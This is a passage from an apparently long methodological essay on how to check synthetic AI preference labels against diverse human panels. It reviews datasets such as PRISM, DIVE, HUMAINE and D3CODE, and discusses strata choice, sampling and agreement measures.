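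Validating synthetic labels is in one way easier than ranking 21 models with similar scores, because a panel only has to estimate an agreement rate for each group. A sample of a hundred people that is too small to produce a useful ranking might still give a decent estimate of how often the labels match people's preferences overall.

The experiment comparing white and representative samples tested seven ways of choosing the people who pick the model. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the representative US sample. The other three drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues measured how well the chosen model served four populations (everyone, non-male people, non-white people and people under 45), using its average rating and the chance that people would choose it in an opening turn. They repeated the draws to get a distribution of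 outcomes for each method.

Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. Samples of 100 men served the whole population worse than representative samples of 100.

It seems odd, then, that 100 white people appeared to serve the whole population better than a representative 100, though at the expense of non-white people. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, but a made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose 70% of people are white and there are only two models, A and B. White people rate A three points higher on average, and everyone else rates B five points higher. Across the population, A leads by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 points. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference among 100 people has a standard error of 3 points, five times A's lead.

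A's expected lead over B is 0.6 points in a representative sample and 3 points in a white sample. With 3 points of noise, the representative sample favors A in about 58% of draws and the white sample in about 84%. A is slightly better for the average person, so the white sample leads to the better choice for the population more often. It does so because it leaves out the people who prefer B, who then get the model they like less in 84% of draws instead of 58%.

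A developer who judged sampling methods by the average outcome would choose the white sample. But the evidence for the experiment's result is limited because the people choosing and the people affected came from the same few hundred participants.

No sampling method could have pleased everyone. The best US model on the choice measure had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared beside three random others. (Pure chance would give 25%.)

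### What each design can validate

DICES-350 and PRISM can each test claims about synthetic labels that the other can't.

| Claim about the labels | DICES-350 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| They match a group's ratings of particular items | Yes, for broad groups | Rarely, since almost every item has one rater |
| They match people's choices between two responses | No, raters judged one reply at a time | Yes |
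| They match people on the questions they would ask | No, the conversations are adversarial | Yes, for short answers in English |
| They match the national population on average | Only after reweighting the equal quotas | Yes, in the UK and US |
| They serve one group worse on the same material | Yes | Only after adjusting for topic |

The entries marked "yes" still have limits. The same 23 Black raters judged all 350 conversations in DICES-350, so adding conversations would show more about those raters' views but wouldn't make them more representative of Black Americans. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so a labeler that does well on PRISM might not do well on long answers.

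With a census-matched sample, the total can also be exactly right while every group's figure is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an extreme example with two groups of equal size. Option A appeals to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its prediction of 50% for the whole population is right, although its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

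### Dividing the items within each group

A newer dataset, DIVE, shows how to keep shared items without asking each person for 12 hours of work. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied how harmful people found 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt. They crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to get 30 cells, and recruited 23 to 25 people from the US and UK for each cell. After quality checks, 637 raters remained, or about 21 per cell.

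Rastogi and colleagues divided the 1,000 images among the members of each cell, so each person rated about 50. The average session took 37 minutes. Each cell covered 936 images on average, so the study in effect crossed images with cells rather than with individual people.

DIVE gives much better estimates of group averages than DICES-350 because it has about 127 people in each ethnic group, compared with 21 to 25 in each of DICES-350's four planned groups. Its estimates for single images are worse because each image has about six raters per ethnic group and often just one per cell. A researcher can therefore estimate how often labels match the ratings of Gen Z Black women overall, but not what share of them would call a particular image harmful.

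The differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. For Gen Z against Gen X, the probability was 0.503, almost exactly chance, yet Rastogi and colleagues report a significant effect of age (p < 0.01). With nearly 32,000 responses, a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter.

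When people rated how harmful others would find the image, all three gaps narrowed, to 0.52 for gender, 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.502 for age. Asking panelists what others would think may therefore hide some of the disagreement the panel is meant to detect.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether narrow groups share a view more than broad ones do. They divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters and 1.3 for Black millennials, but 1.06 for Black Gen X raters, 1.12 for Black raters overall, and 1.04 for Gen Z overall. They conclude that intersections reveal more cohesive views, but of the 31 combinations of two attributes they tested, only the results for Black Gen Z raters and Black millennials remained significant after correction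 for multiple testing.

These averages lead to different decisions on a modest number of images. In a simulation, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that would usually be unsafe by the group's average but safe by the others'. Among 450 images involving bias, Black, Latino and South Asian raters as groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the rest would have passed, or about 6% of a set that already favored disagreement. A labeler could get all of these images wrong for one of the groups and lose only a few points of agreement.

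DIVE's comparison with experts seems to contradict DICES. Experts in DICES-350 flagged many conversations that the crowd passed, while the policy-trained raters behind DIVE passed many images, especially ones involving bias, that the diverse raters considered harmful. DIVE's design made this result more likely, because Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each person's two harm scores and chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. A majority of the policy raters had flagged about 53% of images in the original collection but only 24% of those in DIVE, so DIVE had a much larger share of images that they could have missed. The two datasets don't show whether experts are generally stricter or more lenient than the public.

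Recruitment also affected whom the strata represent. Rastogi and colleagues accepted only people who had at least a technical or community college education and had opted in to seeing harmful content. To fill their "East Asian" cells, they combined the platform's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, so a labeler that matches this stratum may not match either group.

They also asked a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters) to rate the images. Telling the model which group to represent raised its average rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.024 to 0.23. Occhipinti and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from persona conditioning. However, the correlation rose by a similar amount for every group, and the near-zero starting point suggests that the plain prompt hardly worked. The longer prompt may simply have made the model do the task. A better test would be to give the model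 the wrong group's profile and check whether the correlation falls.

### Combining shared prompts with people's own

Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, combines the approaches of DICES and PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Some conversations opened with a prompt from a fixed list and others with one the participant wrote. Either way, the participant chose the best of four responses and then wrote the later prompts.

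At least ten people judged the same set of responses to each of 2,582 prompts. These shared prompts allow comparisons between groups, and the participants' own prompts cover what people want to ask. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues also built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, with 2,215 people in total.

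Ten people per prompt is still few for a panel. A group that makes up a fifth of the panel has two members per prompt, so, as with DIVE's cells, only averages over many prompts are informative.

Zhang and colleagues' bigger contribution is their argument that sampling diverse people isn't enough if the responses are all alike. Their example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want an answer that draws on faith and another a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, both may choose the warmest, and the data will show them agreeing.

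To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using samples of 3,000 that matched each country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. Three responses reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, or an emphasis on security or self-expression. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely.

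People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English the models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the models' range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four ordinary responses to a prompt included at least one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

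The 41% figure depends on excluding every choice of the default answer. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% for an even split. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default was usually secular or self-expressive, which gave those values two of the four options. That is a fair reason, but it means the survey partly measures what people want when the default isn't available. Many people, at least in the US, seem happy with the default. Zhang and colleagues say that substantial variation remains when they include it.

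The designers of a panel therefore have to choose which pairs of responses to show. If both responses come from ordinary sampling, labels might match every group equally well because the groups have little to disagree about. That would be good evidence for labels on pairs like these, which may be enough if the developer will label only such pairs, but poor evidence for labels on pairs that differ in values. A panel could include both kinds of pair and report their agreement rates separately, since a combined rate would depend on the arbitrary ratio between them.

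PRISM has the same weakness in its later turns, where both responses came from one model. Kirk and colleagues found that these responses were more alike than the opening ones, and that people gave them closer scores. The opening turns are therefore better for testing labels. But even their responses, which came from 21 different models, were too similar for Zhang and colleagues to train a model toward traditional or security-minded values.

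### The 2026 datasets

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) again used a fully crossed design, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, selected to favor borderline cases, from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Letting traits interact, so that education could matter more for some people than for others, raised their share to 6.9%.

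This fits the small group differences in DIVE, but 2.3% of the variance is more than it sounds. If a single trait that split the raters evenly accounted for all of it, the two halves would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Li and colleagues also point out that the prompts differ so much in harmfulness that they leave little variance for the raters to explain. If a panel used prompts that were more similar in harmfulness, raters would account for a larger share of the variance, even if the same raters disagreed by the same amount. Researchers should therefore base their plans on differences in ratings or agreement rates, which don't depend on this mix of prompts.

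Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, the largest of the new datasets, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK chose their own topics and compared 28 models in live conversations. All three work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. HUMAINE's 22 strata are defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and each has 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons.

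In HUMAINE's live conversations, each message goes to both models at once, so the person sees two responses to the same words throughout. If people talked to each model separately, one model's short answer might lead to different follow-up questions, and the person would be judging two different conversations. But the design doesn't stop older and younger people from choosing different topics.

Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard hides meaningful differences, which seems right, although the figures don't separate what older people like from what they ask about. The ranks are also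 somewhat noisy. The 28 models form 378 pairs, so even the largest stratum has only about seven comparisons per pair if they are spread evenly, and many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable.

Older people also declared more ties, in 12.5% of comparisons for those 55 and over and 9.7% for those under 35. Dropping ties before computing agreement would therefore discard a larger share of the older group's answers. If the panel keeps ties and the labeling model never declares one, the extra ties alone will make the labels' agreement lower with older people than with younger people.

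Pooling HUMAINE's balanced strata produced unbalanced data. Petrova and colleagues recruited for each stratum separately, but everyone has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, so someone recruited for their politics also adds to the count for their ethnic group. In the subset that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed, one ethnic group contributed 14,266 votes and another only 1,392. A quota on one attribute guarantees a minimum for each of its groups, but the other quotas can still make the pooled total lopsided. Petrova and colleagues handle this by modeling all the attributes together and weighting the overall results to the census.

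*PLURAL* (2026) draws on a values survey answered by 2,000 people in 20 countries, with 100 in each, chosen to match the population on sex, age and education. A language model turned their answers into prompts with preferred and rejected responses, so the dataset contains no human judgments of AI responses. A developer who checked synthetic labels against these preferences would be comparing one model's output with another's. Researchers could still use the same sampling plan to recruit people and ask them to judge AI responses directly.

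## Which groups should be strata?

Each stratum needs its own quota of raters, so researchers have to decide which groups are worth the cost. They can justify a quota for a group because its ratings may differ from other people's, because its members would suffer if the labels were wrong, or because a law or a principle of fairness calls for a separate result.

These reasons often apply to different groups. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that Americans who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts much less offensive than other people did. This group's ratings differ, but labeling such posts offensive doesn't harm its members in the way that labeling the posts inoffensive harms Black readers.

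Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no difference in how well models matched men and women, but the law can still be a reason to stratify by sex. The UK's Equality Act prohibits discrimination by sex, and New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. A developer whose labels train an assistant to compare job applicants would want separate figures for men and women, even if the figures turned out to be identical.

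| Possible stratum | Do its ratings differ? | Would wrong labels harm it? | Does law or fairness call for a separate result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with strongly racist beliefs | Yes, on anti-Black posts | Rarely | No |
| Men and women, for a hiring tool | Little, in the rating data | Yes | Often |
| Speakers of African American English | Unclear | Yes, if labels treat the dialect as offensive | Possibly, through rules on race |
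| Adults who don't read English | Unknown until someone asks them | Yes, if the assistant serves them | Depends on the country |

The reason for including a group also determines when researchers can drop it. If they included it only because they expected its ratings to differ, and a reasonably large pilot finds no difference, they can assign the raters to other groups. If they included it for legal or harm-related reasons, they should keep the stratum, and the lack of a difference is worth reporting.

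### Demographics and individual ratings

Demographic strata are the easiest to recruit, because recruitment platforms already record their members' age, gender and ethnicity. But these attributes predict little about how an individual will rate a text.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five American datasets, with 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a given person would rate a text. They gave one version only the text, another the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text and an ID number for the person.

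When the test texts were new but the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, the demographic details improved its predictions. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the details to the ID gave no further benefit. When the people were new, neither helped more than negligibly.

The improvement for familiar people came mostly from those with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, that description identifies him. For people with common profiles, such as the 17 White women in their fifties with college degrees in the offensiveness data, the gains were neither consistent nor substantial.

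The model may have missed some real patterns because it had too little training data. For offensiveness, it learned from 183 people's annotations and predicted those of 53 others. A handful of Black annotators spread across age groups would be too few for it to learn much about any of those groups. Still, the result held on all five tasks, each averaged over 30 training runs.

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) seems to contradict this. In the two datasets that had demographic information, knowing the raters' demographics helped the model predict how much they would disagree about a text. But predicting disagreement is different from predicting each person's answer, since a mixed set of three or five people might disagree more than a uniform set even if nobody can predict their individual answers. The demographic profiles might also have been detailed enough to identify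 individual workers.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, ran regressions on ten datasets and also found that annotators' traits explained little of the variance in ratings, between 0.5% and 10.6%. In an American election survey, by contrast, traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how people voted for president in 2012.

Their regression gives each trait a single effect across all the texts in a dataset. If women rated jokes about women one point higher than men did, and jokes about men one point lower, the two differences would cancel and gender would appear to have no effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) by looking at the variation within each item. Even so, no single attribute explained more than 1.7% of that variation in DICES, 2.6% in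 a dataset of Reddit comments, or 6.2% in D3CODE, which has raters from 21 countries.

### A small share of variance can hide a large disagreement

These percentages look too small to justify a quota, but the share of variance is a misleading guide to minorities. Suppose a group N makes up a share $w$ of the population and everyone else belongs to M. If $p_N$ and $p_M$ are the shares of each group who prefer response A, and $\bar{p}$ is the share of the whole population who do, then group membership explains this fraction of the variance in people's choices:

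$$\frac{w(1-w)(p_M - p_N)^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

In the nine-to-one population, 70% of M and 30% of N prefer A, so group membership explains 0.09 × 0.16 / 0.224, or 6.4%, of the variance. That is only slightly more than the strongest attribute in D3CODE explains, even though the two groups have opposite majorities. With the same views, membership would explain 16% if N were half the population and 1.5% if N were 2% of it. A researcher who chose strata by variance explained would therefore tend to leave out small groups, even those that disagreed strongly with everyone else.

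Pairwise agreement between raters can also make a difference between groups look small. Wang and colleagues found that two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%. When groups count equally, this gap is the average over items of $(p_M - p_N)^2$, where $p_M$ and $p_N$ are the shares of each group that prefer a given response. A gap of 0.031 therefore corresponds to a difference of about 18 points on a typical item, more than enough to change some groups' majorities. The gap was smaller for most attributes.

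Such differences are easier to see in group averages, which smooth out individual quirks. Wang and colleagues gave language models the raters' profiles and asked them to predict each rater's judgment. The profiles raised accuracy for individuals only from 0.587 to 0.589 at best, but they reduced the squared error of the predicted group averages from 0.263 to 0.230.

Part of that improvement may come from more varied answers rather than from knowledge of the groups. Without profiles, a model tends to predict the same yes or no for every rater, so its predicted average is close to 0 or 1. Profiles make its answers vary, and when people are divided, almost any variation brings the predicted average closer to the real one.

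In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied which language model responses people prefer. Such preferences are closer to preference labels than ratings of single texts are. The study found significant demographic divides and identified wording, such as tentative phrasing, that predicted differences between groups. A pilot should therefore probably include some response pairs that differ mainly in tone.

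### Attitudes and political views

Sap and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of demographics with attitudes. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were vulgar. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted speech and respect for tradition.

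The table shows how traits were related to a person's average offensiveness rating of the anti-Black posts. For race and gender, Sap and colleagues reported the difference between groups in standard deviations. The last column gives every result as the share of variance explained, based on the sample's mix of people.

| Trait | Reported association | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Correlation of −0.51 | 26% |
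| Belief that hate speech does harm | Correlation of 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted speech | Correlation of −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | Correlation of −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women higher) | 0.32 standard deviations | 2.5% |
| Race (Black participants higher) | 0.30 standard deviations | 1% |

Race scores low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. With equal numbers of Black and White participants, the same difference would explain about 2%, still far less than politics does.

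The attitude figures probably overstate the link between attitudes and ratings. Each person's score averages five posts, which removes much of the noise in single ratings. The scale of racist beliefs also measures something very close to what the participants were judging. The tradition the scale comes from includes an item denying that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts asked why there is no White history month. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the ratings could have influenced their answers.

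The attitude that best predicts ratings also depends on the type of post. Respect for tradition best predicted how offensive people found vulgar posts (a correlation of 0.25), but no attitude significantly predicted this for posts in African American English. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did and vulgar posts as more offensive. If a panel pooled these two types, the differences would partly cancel, and labels that leaned toward liberals' ratings on both could seem to match liberals and conservatives about equally well.

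Measuring attitudes doesn't guarantee better predictions. Among the datasets Hu and Collier analyzed, traits explained 3.6%, 4.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the three that recorded attitudes, and more than 9% in two that recorded only basic demographics. A more detailed description of each person can help more. In *iNews* (2025), which recorded readers' emotional responses to news, the content alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how stirred people felt. Adding an extensive set of personal traits raised this to 28.6%, and treating every reader separately raised it only to 31.7%.

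A long questionnaire is impractical for recruitment, but a single question may be enough to fill a quota. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, Sap and colleagues replaced each attitude scale with the one question that had best predicted ratings in their first study. They also recruited by race and politics together, so that two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters rated each post. For most panels, one question about politics is a reasonable compromise, because the answer predicts ratings on several kinds of item and recruiters don't have to ask people how racist they are. The questionnaire can still include the narrower attitudes for later analysis, without quotas for them.

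### Can one political group speak for another?

If Democrats could accurately report what Republicans find offensive, a panel could include fewer Republicans. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, tested this on 2,338 YouTube comments about the news. Raters judged whether each comment offended them and then guessed how members of other political groups would judge it. The researchers call these guesses vicarious annotations.

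The table compares the guesses about each group with its members' own ratings. It uses chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance.

| Group | Members with each other | Democrats' guesses | Republicans' guesses | Independents' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | – | 0.140 | 0.183 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.127 | – | 0.163 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.145 | 0.171 | – |

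Independents' guesses matched individual Democrats and Republicans slightly better than members of the same party matched each other. This is weak evidence that Independents are good substitutes, because it is a very low standard. When two Republicans agree only slightly more than chance, a guess can match individual Republicans as well as other Republicans do and still get the group's average wrong.

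The two parties' guesses about each other were worse. Republicans also agreed with each other more when guessing for Democrats (0.164) than when giving their own views (0.139). A shared stereotype would produce this pattern, because people can agree more easily on what the other side is like than on what they themselves find offensive. Pandita and colleagues suggest that a panel could recruit fewer people from a group if others can represent it, but the agreement they measured is too low to justify doing so here.

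### Measuring ideology outside the United States

Sap and colleagues limited their study to Americans because views of race and politics vary so much between countries. A panel that covers several countries can't use Democrats and Republicans as strata, and none of the obvious replacements works everywhere.

Asking how people voted at the last election is simple, but in a country with eight parties, researchers have to combine some to avoid having too many groups. They can instead ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale, as many international surveys do. But someone who favors high public spending and strict traditional morality may choose the left in one country and the right in another. Dividing each country's respondents into thirds along its own scale would show whether labels favor one side within that country. However, the "right" third in Sweden and the "right" third in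 India would still be different kinds of people, so pooling them would have little meaning.

Questions about particular values work somewhat better across countries. Zhang and colleagues used the contrast between traditional and secular values in five countries, and a panel could use the same contrast to recruit participants. The questions would need careful translation and a pilot to check that people in each country understand them the same way.

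Political questions also carry legal and personal risks. EU data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of data, which researchers may generally process only with explicit consent or on another specific legal basis. Under some governments, an honest answer could endanger the respondent. Questions about family, religion or authority may then be safer than questions about parties, although they can be sensitive too.

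### Language, dialect and country

D3CODE is the main large test of how ratings vary between countries. Its 4,309 raters came from eight regions and judged how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were, with at least three raters from each region for every comment. Wang and colleagues describe a comment on a historically sensitive topic that most raters found inoffensive but a Japanese rater found offensive. A panel without Japanese raters could not detect this disagreement.

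Because everyone read the same English text, differences in ratings can't come from translation. But this design also excluded anyone who didn't read English well, so a stratum called "Japan" would contain only English-reading Japanese people. In many countries, people who read English well are probably younger and more educated than average. Even within one country, an English-only panel can leave people out. An American one can fill its quota of Latino raters without including anyone who would use an assistant in Spanish.

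Translation lets people who don't read English join the panel, but it changes the items they judge. English has one word for "you", while German writers must choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*. If an English pair contains a chatty response and a reserved one, a translator who uses *Sie* in both removes part of the difference between them. The synthetic label for the English pair doesn't cover this changed pair, so the labeling model has to judge the German version separately, and researchers have to check that new label against people who read German.

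Bilingual raters can help separate the effect of translation from the effect of country. Suppose 60% of Americans prefer response A in English, and 45% of Brazilians prefer it in Portuguese. Researchers could randomly assign bilingual Brazilians to read one version or the other. If 58% choose A in English and 46% in Portuguese, translation could account for 12 points of the 15-point gap between the countries. Bilingual people aren't typical of their country, so this is only a rough check. Prompts that people write in their own language avoid translation, but then raters in different countries judge different items.

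Researchers need to ask about dialect separately when recruiting, because race is a poor proxy for it. Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. They note that views of the dialect vary among Black Americans and that many other people now use it online. They recommend including raters who speak it, or who know that its distinctive words aren't inherently offensive. A quota for Black raters would not ensure this, so researchers would have to ask people whether they grew up speaking the dialect or use it now.

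### Choosing strata from a pilot

Pilot data can replace some of these guesses. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding groups whose members agree with each other more, or less, than they agree with everyone else.

In a hypothetical pilot, groups M and N judge the same pairs of responses. Each group splits 70% to 30% on every pair. The two majorities choose the same response on three-quarters of the pairs and different responses on the rest.

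GRASP begins with agreement inside the group. Two members of N choose the same response with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Chance alone would give 50%, because which response appears as A is arbitrary. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}} = 1 - \frac{0.42}{0.50} = 0.16$$

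Researchers then apply the same formula to pairs made of one member and one outsider. A member of N and a member of M agree 58% of the time when their groups share a favorite and 42% of the time when they don't, which averages 54%. They therefore disagree 46% of the time, and the formula gives 1 − 0.46/0.50, or 0.08.

Dividing the first result by the second gives the group association index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with everyone else}} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

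Rastogi and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for the groups in DIVE, with 1 as the baseline.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the index. Researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, which turns "group N" into a random group of the same size, then recalculate the index. They repeat this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random groups have an index above 2, the p-value is 0.012. Each person's ratings stay together in the shuffle because they are related, and treating them as independent would produce too many false positives. Because GRASP tests many groups, it also applies a correction that limits the share of false discoveries.

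Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to DICES-350 and to the D3CODE ratings, which they call D3. The table lists some of the groups the method singled out. They use "Sinosphere" for countries with strong historical Chinese influence.

| Dataset | Group | Raters | Within the group | With everyone else | Index | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
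| DICES-350 | Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | No |
| DICES-350 | Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |
| D3CODE | Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
| D3CODE | North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| D3CODE | Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| D3CODE | Sinosphere, over 50 | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes |
| D3CODE | Gender other than man or woman | 41 | 0.209 | 0.096 | 2.17 | Unclear |

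(For the last group, the paper's text says that the result survives correction, but its results table doesn't mark it that way.)

The regional results are the most convincing because each rests on more than 500 people. The other results may be less reliable. For example, White men were the only group in DICES-350 to pass the corrected test, but there were only nine of them, and another nine might rate quite differently. The relevant attributes also changed with the task. No age group stood out in DICES-350, but in D3CODE the index was significantly above 1 for people aged 18 to 30 and significantly below 1 for people aged 30 to 50. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of strata from DICES will suit another kind of item.

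The test would also let about one group in ten reach p < 0.05 by chance, instead of one in twenty. This is because Prabhakaran and colleagues count only the random groups that are more extreme than the real one in the same direction, whether the real group's value is high or low. They tested 20 overlapping groups in DICES-350, and six had a significant index before correction, so chance would explain perhaps two of them.

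A bigger problem is that the index fails when groups disagree strongly. In the imaginary pilot, suppose N's and M's favorites differ on half of the pairs. Agreement with outsiders then equals chance, and calculating the index requires dividing by zero. If the favorites differ on every pair, agreement with outsiders is −0.16 and the index is −1. Because that is below 1, the group appears to have no shared view. Subtracting agreement with outsiders from agreement within the group avoids this problem. The difference is 0.08 when the favorites differ on a quarter of pairs, 0.16 when they differ on half and 0.32 when they differ on all.

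Prabhakaran and colleagues rank attributes by the highest index of any group within them and recommend recruiting along the highest-ranked ones. This favors attributes with many categories, because each extra category is another chance for a high value by luck. But their idea of using two stages is sound. A broad pool of raters first judges the same items, and the results determine which groups to recruit for a larger, more focused panel.

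GRASP doesn't use the synthetic labels, so it can't show whether they fit a group. In a pilot that already has labels, researchers can apply the same shuffling to the gap in agreement rates. Suppose the labels match 62% of one group's choices and 70% of everyone else's. If random groups of the same size show a gap of eight points or more in 200 of 1,000 shuffles, the pilot gives little reason to think the labels fit the group worse. That doesn't prove they fit equally well, because the test can miss a large real gap when the group is small. Pilot results are therefore better for adding strata than for removing groups that researchers included because of harm or law.

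### Does a stratum assume that its members think alike?

Demographic strata can seem to essentialize people, as if being a woman or being Black determined what someone thinks of a chatbot's answer. The evidence on individual ratings supports this objection. Orlikowski and colleagues could not use demographic profiles to predict new people's ratings, and the text and annotators' traits together left at least 24% of the variance unexplained in every dataset that Hu and Collier examined.

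But a quota for Black raters only guarantees that Black people take part, and doesn't require assuming that they agree. A group whose members disagree with each other needs more raters than a united one, because one or two people can't show the range of its views. Asian women in DICES-350 agreed with outsiders more than with each other, as did Republicans in Pandita and colleagues' YouTube data.

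This reply addresses recruitment better than it addresses how people use the results. If Black raters split 60 to 40 in favor of A, reporting that "Black raters preferred A" invites the error the objection describes. Reporting the full label distribution for each group makes that error less likely. The reply also doesn't justify the categories themselves. "Asian" combines people with origins in India, Korea and the Philippines, and researchers can't find out that these raters disagree if the panel records nothing more specific. Asking raters for more detail about their background than the quotas require takes almost no extra effort and lets researchers regroup them later.

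### Groups found in the ratings

Researchers could derive the groups from the ratings instead of choosing them in advance. Everyone judges a common set of items, and an algorithm clusters people who answer alike. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a person's earlier ratings predicted their later ones far better than their age, gender, race and education did, which suggests that clusters would capture more disagreement than demographic groups do. Clustering also avoids essentializing people, since it groups them only by how they answered.

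Using an algorithm to find groups that differ risks circularity, because it will find differences even in noise. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 pairs by tossing a coin, and a researcher divides them into the half who matched the synthetic labels most often and the half who matched them least. The labels will match about 59% of the first half's choices and 41% of the second half's. This 18-point gap comes only from sorting people by chance results, but it could be mistaken for serious evidence that the labels fail a large group. If the same halves tossed coins for 20 new pairs, the gap would disappear on average.

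Researchers can avoid this by forming the clusters on one set of items and measuring agreement with the labels on another. A gap in agreement between clusters on the second set reflects a stable difference between people. That difference could still be carelessness, since people who always choose the longer answer may just be rushing.

Clusters are hard to use as strata even when they are real. Researchers can't recruit from a cluster directly, because its members don't know they belong to it. Candidates would first have to judge a set of screening items, and the researchers would have to pay for that work even for candidates whose cluster was already full. Reporting results by cluster also doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report them by sex or race. Finally, the clusters may leave out the people most at risk from bad labels if too few of them took part in the pilot to form their own cluster.

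Clusters are more useful for finding attributes that the recruitment plan missed. If the pilot produces two stable clusters, researchers can check whether religion, politics, dialect or anything else in the questionnaire predicts which cluster a person belongs to. If 80% of one cluster is religious but only 30% of the other is, religion becomes a candidate stratum for the main panel, and researchers can check whether the difference holds in the next sample.

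## Should labels be compared with the majority or with the whole distribution?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a match between synthetic labels and a group's ratings. In the nine-to-one population, 70% of group M prefers response A. Suppose one labeling model always picks A and another picks A 70% of the time. A is each model's most common answer, so both match M's majority. The first model matches 70% of M's individual ratings and the second only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But the second reproduces M's label distribution exactly, while the first never gives the answer that 30% of the group prefers.

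Most synthetic preference labels are single choices between two responses, and for these the agreement rate is the best main measure. Distances between distributions become useful when people rate on a scale, or when the labeling model gives a share for each answer. Matching the majority is not enough unless a group's members mostly agree or the developer needs only the more popular answer.

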